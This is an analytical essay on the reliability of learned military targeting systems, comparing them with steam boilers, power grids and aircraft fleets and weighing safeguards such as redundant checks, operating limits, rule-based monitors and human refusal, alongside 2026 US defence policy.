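The first people to run steam engines on American rivers had hardly any of this knowledge. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* dates the first deadly steamboat boiler explosion to 1816, aboard the *Washington*. By one estimate, about 3,270 people died in such explosions over the next 32 years.

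Many explanations of boiler explosions were wrong. Some people thought that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, which then blew up. One reputable engineer thought that water added to an overheated boiler instantly turned into explosive steam. Western boatmen believed that only a sudden rise in pressure could burst a boiler.

In 1830 the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, began to investigate boiler explosions, and the US Treasury soon offered money for experiments. Its researchers built a small glass boiler to watch the water and a larger iron one, and they blew up other boilers in a quarry. They found that the water did not split into gases, that adding water to a boiler full of hot steam lowered the pressure, and that a slow rise in pressure could be as deadly as a quick one. Iron that the water no longer covered grew weaker as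 it heated and cooled.

These results took years to reach the people who needed them. The institute's 1836 report had a separate printing of only 500 copies, and boatmen went on arguing about the causes. In 1849 the Patent Office printed 10,000 copies of a report that included long extracts from the institute's.

Congress passed its first safety law in 1838, after the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. The law required inspections but gave no criteria for them, and the inspectors lived on fees from the boats' owners. A second law, in 1852, capped working pressure at 110 pounds per square inch and required a yearly test with water at one and a half times the working pressure. It also required a safety valve in a locked case to prevent tampering.

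The figures that Langlois and colleagues compiled for the western rivers show how the danger changed. A person-mile is one person carried one mile.

| Period | Explosions | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–1829 | 17 | 38 | 196 |
| 1847–1851 | 68 | 8.7 | 105 |
| 1853–1860 | 47 | 2.3 | 28 |

The rate of boiler explosions fell by about three quarters before the law of 1852, while boatmen still disagreed about the cause. Langlois and colleagues credit much of this to craftsmen who made many small improvements. For example, early pumps stopped feeding water to the boiler whenever the boat stopped, so the water level fell and the exposed iron overheated. A new pump that kept running at the dock solved this. Boatmen already knew that low water went with explosions, though they couldn't explain why.

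The law of 1838 had no measurable effect, but the law of 1852 probably had a large one. Langlois and colleagues estimate that without it, the explosion rate in 1853 would have been more than four times as high. By 1860, the estimated rate without the law was less than twice the actual rate. These estimates come from a first draft. The size of the law's own effect is also uncertain because the better pumps and the Patent Office's report arrived at about the same time.

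This history offers some hope for learned systems, because it shows that a technology can become much safer before its users understand it. But the boatmen learned from hundreds of explosions. The average explosion also became deadlier, killing about 5 people in the 1820s and 12 by mid-century, when the boats were larger and fuller. The average failure of a classifier could likewise become deadlier if an army used a safer version for many more strikes.

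Factory owners used some of the improvements in steam technology to get more power. According to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, a typical steam engine ran at 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 and at 80 in 1890. More than 2,000 boilers exploded in the decade after the society's founding in 1880. Perrow describes something similar in nuclear power, where American companies enlarged a small, safer navy reactor design to an unsafe size to save money.

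Insurers had a more direct interest in safety, since they paid for the damage. Marten's *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872) contains brief accounts of explosions that a British insurance company had collected. Such records are useful, but they cover only accidents. Perrow points out that investigators who find two conditions present at every accident blame them without checking how many plants had both and ran safely.

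In 1905 a boiler exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The factory was using this older boiler as a backup during maintenance on its newer one, according to ASME's *140 Years and Counting*. Massachusetts published boiler laws in 1908, and ASME published the first edition of its national code in 1915. ASME reports that the code grew from 114 pages in that edition to more than 16,000 in the 2001 edition, and that 49 American states and every Canadian province have adopted parts of it by law.

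Almost a century passed between the explosion on the *Washington* and the first national code. *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (Leveson, 1994) compares early steam engines with the computers that control dangerous equipment. The comparison fits learned systems at least as well. The Franklin Institute was only starting its experiments 14 years after the *Washington* exploded, and today's methods of image recognition became popular about that long ago, around 2012. That starting date is arbitrary, however, since researchers had already been working on neural networks for decades.

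### The blackout of August 2003

Engineers who understand every part of a system may still not predict how the parts will fail together. Perrow placed power grids on the linear side of his chart, beside dams and railways, so they should rarely have normal accidents. However, he rated them as tightly coupled. Brown (2018) explains in *Keeping the Lights On* that power stations must generate electricity at the moment people use it, because storing it is rarely affordable.

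On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an estimated 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). The task force traced the blackout's start to northern Ohio, where FirstEnergy ran the grid.

1. From 12:15 p.m., wrong input data disabled a program that a regional coordinator used to check the state of the grid.
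2. At 1:31, a generating unit near Cleveland shut down.
3. Shortly after 2:14, the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room failed.
4. From 3:05, three of the company's high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and switched off, which pushed their load onto other lines.
5. At 4:06, a heavily overloaded line into northern Ohio switched off, and the blackout began to spread across other companies' grids.

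The alarm software was meant to alert operators to events on the grid with lights and sounds, according to IT World Canada. The operators got no alert when the software itself failed. EEPower's *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault* reports that they didn't know their monitoring software wasn't working, so they could easily take the lack of alarms to mean that all was well. Between 3:36 and 3:43, staff at a nuclear power station telephoned twice about sudden jumps in voltage. By 3:46 the company and its neighbours had begun to see the danger. At that point, only cutting off a large part of the power to Cleveland and Akron might have stopped the blackout, but nobody did this.

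Safety devices also spread the failure. Each line and generator had automatic switches that disconnected it before it suffered damage. As each one disconnected, the remaining lines had to carry more power, and their switches then disconnected them too.

Engineers had good theories for every part of this. They could calculate the load on each line, and the rules required them to run the grid so that it could survive losing any single major component. Combinations of failures are much harder to check. A grid with 10,000 components has 10,000 possible single failures, about 50 million pairs and about 167 billion groups of three. Engineers can calculate what any one combination would do, but they can't check them all. The calculations also leave out alarm software and trees.

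The blackout therefore looks more like a normal accident than the grid's place on the chart suggests. A software fault and some overgrown trees were unrelated until the fault hid the trees' effects. But *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the industry's reliability council, declined to list a failed alarm or a tree as a cause, and blamed the people and organisations that had let such faults matter. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* likewise called the blackout preventable, and asked both countries to make the reliability rules compulsory. By the standard that Perrow applied to Bhopal, mistakes this large would make the blackout an ordinary accident rather than a normal one.

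### Grounded fleets

Engines can fail one at a time, but engines of the same type can also share a fault, as copies of a learned model can. In June 2014, the engine of an American F-35 fighter caught fire during take-off in Florida. The Pentagon grounded all its F-35s in early July because they all used the same type of engine. Engineers found that fan blades had rubbed too hard against a seal, and the fleet returned to limited flying in mid-July, with regular engine inspections.

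Airlines grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for longer, though the fault was in its flight controls, not its engines. Boeing had argued to regulators that a new control system was safe because it had worked well in a military tanker. But the system worked differently in the airliner, and nobody told the pilots about key differences. Kroll and colleagues report that fatal accidents followed and that the whole fleet was grounded for well over a year. An army would make a similar mistake if it trusted a classifier in the jungle because it had worked well in the desert.

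Engines that wear out fail at different times, so the first failure can warn a commander before most of the fleet is lost. Suppose 100 engines share a design fault that destroys each of them at some random point between 500 and 1,500 hours of use. If all of them have flown the same number of hours, the first will fail at about 510 hours on average, while the average engine would last 1,000. A commander who grounds the fleet within ten flying hours of the first failure will lose about one more engine. A new decoy gives no such warning, because it can fool every copy of an AI model on the day it first appears. Some faults in conventional equipment also give no warning, such as the software fault that affected several F-22s at once when they crossed the International Date Line.

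### Property by property

| Property | Engines and electrical systems | Learned systems |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of failure | Good for single parts, weak for combinations | Good for some small networks, absent for most new pictures |
| Breakdown | Wear is often gradual, the final break often sudden | Can be sudden from one picture to the next |
| Visible warning | Cracks, leaks and heat, if somebody looks | Often none, since confidence can stay high |
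| Shared faults | Design faults, with wear spreading out the failures | Every copy has the same faults |
| Hostile search for weaknesses | Jamming, deception and bombing | Camouflage, decoys and altered pictures |
| Proof of a repair | A test at a known load | A new set of tests on sample cases |

Of the features compared here, facing an enemy who searches for weaknesses is the least distinctive of learned systems. Ding and Dafoe recount that Russia jammed Japanese warships' radios as early as 1904, and that the French and British fed false signals to German bombers in the First World War. By one estimate, Allied countermeasures in the Second World War made German anti-aircraft fire 70 to 75 percent less effective. A postwar American survey judged that systematic bombing of Germany's electricity supply would have crippled its war industry. Radio and radar engineers have thus spent a century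 designing equipment that enemies try to fool. Engines are less like classifiers in this respect, because an enemy usually has to damage an engine physically to stop it.

Classifiers may fail without warning mostly because the technology is new. Steamboats got reliable glass water gauges only around 1850, more than 30 years after the first deadly explosion. Engineers may likewise develop confidence scores that fall when a classifier can't judge an input reliably, and some programs can already reject unfamiliar pictures. But the blackout shows that warnings can fail in an old technology too.

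In a 2017 report to the Pentagon, quoted in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, the science advisers known as JASON called deep neural networks "immature" in reliability, maintainability and many related qualities, which suggests that these could improve with time. They also doubted that engineers could readily check such networks with their usual methods for validating software. If that doubt is justified, researchers will need a different kind of system or proof, not just more time.

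People who expect learned systems to become well understood, as boilers did, can point out that a sceptic in 1830 could have doubted that anyone would ever explain boiler explosions. They can also point to progress since 2017. Tools for proving how neural networks behave now handle far larger networks, and researchers can find and weaken some of the shortcuts that models learn.

The main argument against these comparisons is that a boiler has a much simpler job, holding steam, which a formula can describe completely. Target recognition has no such formula, so a theory of why classifiers fail is harder to develop. The Franklin Institute's measurements of iron's strength were also still true of the same iron decades later, whereas retraining a model can make old measurements of its errors useless. Researchers do keep what they learn about training methods, but that knowledge is more like a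 boilermaker's experience than a table of the strength of iron.

Another lasting difference is that engines are easier to test for wartime conditions. Engineers can reproduce much of what war does to an engine on a test stand, because heat, speed and load affect it the same way in peacetime. Scharre notes that the driverless car company Waymo had driven more than 10 million miles on public roads by 2019, while armed forces have little or no real wartime data to test their systems on. Even with better theory, developers can't test a system on images of decoys that an enemy has not yet built.

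Warnings about military AI may become clearer and accident records better over time, as they did for boilers. Armies are much less likely to get a test for target recognition comparable to a boiler's pressure test, because they would have to know how demanding conditions will be in the next war.

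## Safeguards and the failures they add

Armies can't test target recognition the way inspectors test a boiler, so they add safeguards to limit the harm when a learned system errs. But every safeguard is another part that can fail or interact with faults elsewhere. The bomber that crashed at Thule was a backup for a radar's communications, and the false alarms of June 1980 came from a message meant to check the lines. An army choosing a safeguard therefore has to weigh the harm it prevents against its cost and the failures it could cause.

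### A second check

Suppose a reviewer misses 1 wrong target in 100. Adding a second, equally good reviewer cuts the joint miss rate to 1 in 10,000 if the two err independently. But if a tenth of each reviewer's misses come from a shared cause, such as an outdated database that both consult, that cause alone makes both miss 1 wrong target in 1,000.

| Number of checks | All miss, if independent | All miss, if a tenth of misses are shared |
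|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |

With a shared cause, a third reviewer adds almost nothing, and the army would gain more by correcting the database.

Sagan also turned from nuclear weapons to the guards who protect nuclear sites. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to add guards at American nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan argued that more guards might produce less security. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) lists Sagan's three mechanisms as common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

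Common-mode error is the shared failure in the table. Social shirking means that people do less because they expect others to do the work. Suppose a careful reviewer misses 1 percent of errors, but each of two reviewers misses 10 percent because the other will also look. If their misses are independent, together they miss 1 percent, no better than one careful reviewer. Software can also lead people to check less, as it may have at Minab, where some staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence.

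Overcompensation means taking more risk because a safeguard is in place. If a new check halves the error rate but a commander responds by ordering three times as many strikes, the number of mistaken strikes rises by half.

Ghaffarzadegan simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of the three mechanisms. The simulation shows that these mechanisms can work under its assumptions, but not how often they operate in real guard forces. Sagan accepted that his argument did not rule out a large benefit from extra guards, so it supports checking how a backup changes people's behaviour, but not doing without backups.

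### Limits on place, time and targets

An operating limit can cap the harm even if nobody can predict the system's behaviour. A drone with two missiles can make at most two wrong attacks, whatever its classifier does. Area limits are especially effective because the area a drone can search grows with the square of the distance it is allowed to travel from a fixed point. A drone confined to within 2 kilometres of that point can search about 13 square kilometres, compared with 314 if the limit is 10 kilometres.

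The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires a weapon to complete each engagement within a time and area consistent with its commander's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get input from its operator before continuing.

These limits make the weapon less effective, since a launcher that drives out of the permitted area escapes. They can also introduce new failures. If an enemy feeds false satellite signals to a drone, its computer may calculate that it is inside the permitted area when it is outside. A time limit depends on a clock, and a clock error disabled the Patriot at Dhahran. Asking the operator requires a radio link, so an enemy can stop the weapon by jamming it. Stopping is usually better than continuing, but not if the weapon was defending a base.

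Limiting how much ammunition each drone carries reduces the harm one drone can do, but a force may compensate by using more drones. If it replaces drones carrying 12 missiles with drones carrying two, it needs six times as many to deliver the same firepower. If all the drones run the same model, a fault in that model could still send every missile to a wrong target.

Limits on targets depend on definitions. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may engage only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a drone swarm sent to attack a formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear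 whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. If they may, they have to identify which tanks belonged to the formation, because the operator's original selection is no longer enough to do so.

Limiting the area in which a weapon may strike does not protect anything inside that area. The missiles at Minab hit the site that planners had chosen, so a smaller area would have made no difference.

### A simple monitor over the learned part

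Engineers can place a short program with hand-written rules between the classifier and the weapon. It might block any shot within 500 metres of a listed hospital, any shot at an aircraft that identifies itself as friendly, and any third shot within a minute unless a person approves it. These rules don't depend on why the classifier chose a target, and engineers can read the whole program and prove much of what it will do.

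A draft defence bill that a US Senate committee approved in June 2026 would require ways to intervene in or terminate a system's operation, and fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

Monitors also block correct attacks. Suppose a weapon makes 1,000 attacks, ten of them on wrong targets. A monitor that stops eight of those ten but also blocks 5 percent of the correct attacks will block about 50 correct attacks, or about six for every wrong one it stops. That may be worthwhile for planned strikes, because staff can check a blocked strike and try again. For an air defence battery, each of the 50 blocked attacks could let a missile through.

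A monitor can follow its rules perfectly and still fail because its information is wrong or incomplete. Its list of protected sites may omit a hospital that opened last year. If it uses the same camera as the classifier, a dirty lens can cause errors in both. Rules also work best on quantities engineers can define, such as distance and rate of fire. No short rule can recognise an ambulance, so the monitor is weakest at recognising objects, which is the job the army wanted a learned system to do.

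An enemy who learns a monitor's rules can exploit them, for example by sending a false friendly reply that stops every battery with that monitor from firing. A fail-safe can also return control to a person at a bad moment. When the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disconnected, the aircraft was still flyable, but the pilots lost control of it.

### Different models

Dietterich recommends building AI systems from ensembles of diverse models, to reduce the risk that any one model contains a critical error. Models from different suppliers share many errors, so the gain is smaller than it would be with independent ones. Even with independent errors, the benefit depends on how the army combines the answers. Suppose three models each find 90 percent of targets and wrongly flag 5 percent of harmless objects:

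| Rule for flagging a target | Targets found | Harmless objects flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any one model | 99.9% | 14.3% |
| At least two | 97.2% | 0.7% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.01% |

Requiring all three models to agree protects civilians best but misses more than a quarter of the targets. The army must also test three models, and crews must learn the weaknesses of each. If the models don't vote and different drones carry different ones, half a fleet may attack a vehicle that the other half treats as friendly.

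The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, also favours using several suppliers, but mainly to avoid dependence on any one of them. It orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially alter it without the government's knowledge and approval. This guards against a common-cause failure in which a supplier's decision or secret update affects every copy at once. But it also means that a supplier who discovers a dangerous fault can't switch the system off while officials decide how to respond.

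### A person who can refuse

A person blocks errors only if they can realistically refuse. To do that, they need time, information from outside the system, and an organisation that doesn't punish refusal. Meeting these conditions slows decisions and requires more staff.

Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security notes that this phrase has no agreed definition, and that American diplomats defended the vagueness in 2016 by arguing that the right level varies with circumstances. A flexible standard makes sense when one policy covers both missile defence and planned strikes, but it is difficult to show that anyone has broken it.

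Armed forces sometimes keep more human control over their weapons than the technology requires. Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each target. A commander can adopt a rule like this without any new engineering, and can abandon it just as easily.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes a revision of American targeting doctrine approved in April 2026. The revision envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of future warfare may require fully autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This is compatible with the doctrine, whose chapter concerns the future,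 but there is little certainty about how long the present practice will last.

Dietterich also proposes that AI systems watch the human team for overconfidence, complacency and reduced attention, and halt operations when they detect them. This could catch a crew that has stopped checking. But somebody would have to show that software can recognise complacency in a command post, and a false halt during a missile attack could lead to the deaths of the people the system was meant to protect.

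### What the American rules require

Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing against enemies who adapt, and analysis of unanticipated behaviour. Changes made after the main operational tests must be tested to ensure that they haven't degraded critical safety features. The military must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings, inputs and use. This addresses distribution shift directly, though the directive doesn't use the term.

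Two of its requirements are hard to satisfy together. Testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon's algorithms using new data, and they must also check each change. Retraining can turn right answers into wrong ones anywhere in a model, so even a quick update needs a long test.

Senior officials must review and approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version needs new approval if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval doesn't cover it. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt if they target objects and not people. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

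Breaking Defense (2023) reported that experts thought the 2023 revision of the directive turned a vague review into a clear procedure without imposing major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked for transparent reviews and few waivers, and pointed out that the directive does not bind the CIA.

The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. It therefore probably does not cover Maven's target lists or the chatbot behind the false report on the Chinese ship. In both cases, people would have used weapons based on the output of software outside the directive, and rules that apply only to weapons would not catch errors in that intelligence.

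*Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), from Britain's Ministry of Defence, covers AI across defence, not only in weapons. NATO's 2021 AI strategy commits its members to principles much like the American ones, including the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. But these principles do not include an approval procedure for individual weapons like the one in Directive 3000.09.

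NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. That deadline passed in September, and no public report of a new version had appeared by early October.

### The push for speed

In the Pentagon's January AI strategy, Defense Secretary Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). He listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers", and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. He also wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release.

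A 30-day deadline leaves little time to test a new model. Supporting a claim that its failure rate is below one in 1,000 would take 3,000 trials without a failure, which would fill all 30 days at 100 live trials a day. Many commercial models will only draft text or summarise reports, and testers can check such work much faster than live firing. The deadline is most worrying where a new model feeds into decisions about targets.

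In remarks published by Air University, Hegseth said that barriers, including those in testing, "are now treated as operational risks". Delay can kill. On the second day of the Iran war, an undetected drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a 28 September order meant to get drone defences to troops sooner. Under the order, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Officials may grant interim approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk, and the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk.

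Dropping duplicate reviews is sensible if the second would only repeat the first, but dangerous if the new use differs in an important way that nobody recognises. Boeing, for example, relied on a control system's record in a tanker to support its use in the 737 MAX. The order also requires a signed explanation for every rejected request. Recorded reasons are useful, but officials have an incentive to approve doubtful cases if approval takes less effort and attracts less attention than refusal.

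In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office, which should provide an independent check, to cut its staff by about half. The Arms Control Association reports that the latest budget request would reduce the office's funding by two-thirds, although the Senate draft would make it responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies.

The same draft would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own operational test authority, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Testers inside such a command would know the weapons well and could work quickly. But they would answer to the commander who wants the weapons in service, so they would be more likely to miss the same faults as the developers. In the terms of the first table, the army would still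 have two checks, but they would be less independent.

At least one recent rule favours caution over speed. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since September, people must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical software. Teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test the change. If a model is found to insert the same fault into many programs, these records will help engineers find the affected programs.

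The Senate draft could also limit the waivers by writing the review of autonomous weapons into law. A directive currently requires the review, so the board that waives non-statutory requirements may be able to set parts of it aside. The draft had not become law by early October.

### Reporting failures

Testing will miss some failures, so an army also has to learn from the ones that happen in use. Dietterich notes that highly reliable organisations treat a long run without failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. He cites Scharre's account of how the US Navy adopted high reliability practices on its Aegis cruisers after the *Vincennes* shootdown.

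Near-misses are useful to study because they are more common than accidents. Suppose a type of fault causes 50 near-misses for every accident. Even if crews report only one in five, engineers can expect ten reports for each accident. The Senate draft would create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near-misses. If the repository covers chatbots, engineers could use it to learn whether the false report about the Chinese ship was a rare mistake or one of many.

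Collecting failure reports also creates a security risk, because a detailed list of what fools American drones would be extremely useful to an enemy who stole it. Crews who expect punishment will report less, and a commander may hide failures that threaten a favoured programme. American civil aviation reduces the fear of punishment by having pilots send confidential reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. A military version could let crews report to an office outside their chain of command, and share the type of failure widely while restricting the details.

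Oversight from outside the military looks less likely. Nguyen and Horowitz note that NSPM-11 places accountability for AI in the chain of command rather than with external regulators. Commanders can act quickly on what they learn, but Sagan's nuclear cases show how readily a chain of command can settle for an explanation such as a faulty chip or a wrong tape.

Sharing safety information between countries is even harder. In *More Will Be Worse*, Sagan expected new nuclear states to avoid detailed talks with the United States about safety, for fear of exposing their weaknesses. He favoured sharing technology that improved only safety and security, but warned that a broad policy of making their arsenals safer could backfire. One danger is that a state might overcompensate, keeping its weapons at higher readiness because it believed them to be safe. Similarly, an army that learned from an ally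 how to prevent one kind of drone accident could decide to fly its drones with less supervision.

### Giving up some uses

Perrow's most drastic safeguard is to do without the technology. In *Normal Accidents*, he compared each technology's potential for catastrophe with the cost of its alternatives, and concluded that nuclear weapons and nuclear power should be abandoned. His method works better for individual uses of military AI than for the whole field, because the potential harm and the alternatives vary widely from one use to another.

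The decision to launch nuclear weapons is the clearest case for not using AI. An error could kill millions, and people can make the decision themselves. The Senate draft would prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not prohibit AI in nuclear targeting, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. That gap matters because a person who decides on a launch may still rely on targets that software chose.

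Human Rights Watch wants to go much further, with a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates others. A treaty could ease each side's fear that the other will gain an advantage if it holds back. But governments would have to agree on what to ban, and a weapon that requires human approval can look identical to one that doesn't.

Refusing to use AI can also lead to deaths. NSPM-11 states that AI can protect troops and enable precise operations that minimise harm to civilians. It offers no evidence, but the claim is plausible in some cases, since Maven once found a shepherd on a video far faster than an analyst had. Civilians may not benefit overall, because more precise strikes can still kill more people if commanders order many more of them. The directive also accepts some risk. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels, and adds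 that this "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

Dietterich proposes not using AI wherever the people around it cannot achieve high reliability. He gives the example of police in South Wales, who used face recognition 15 times at public events. The system helped catch 234 people with outstanding warrants but raised 2,451 false alarms, so 91 percent of its alarms were wrong. He thinks careful procedures, including a human check of every alarm, could make even this system reliable. An officer wearing the same software on a body camera, facing someone believed to be armed, would have no chance to make those checks. By the same reasoning, an army could give a target classifier to analysts who have time and other sources, but not to a squad under fire.
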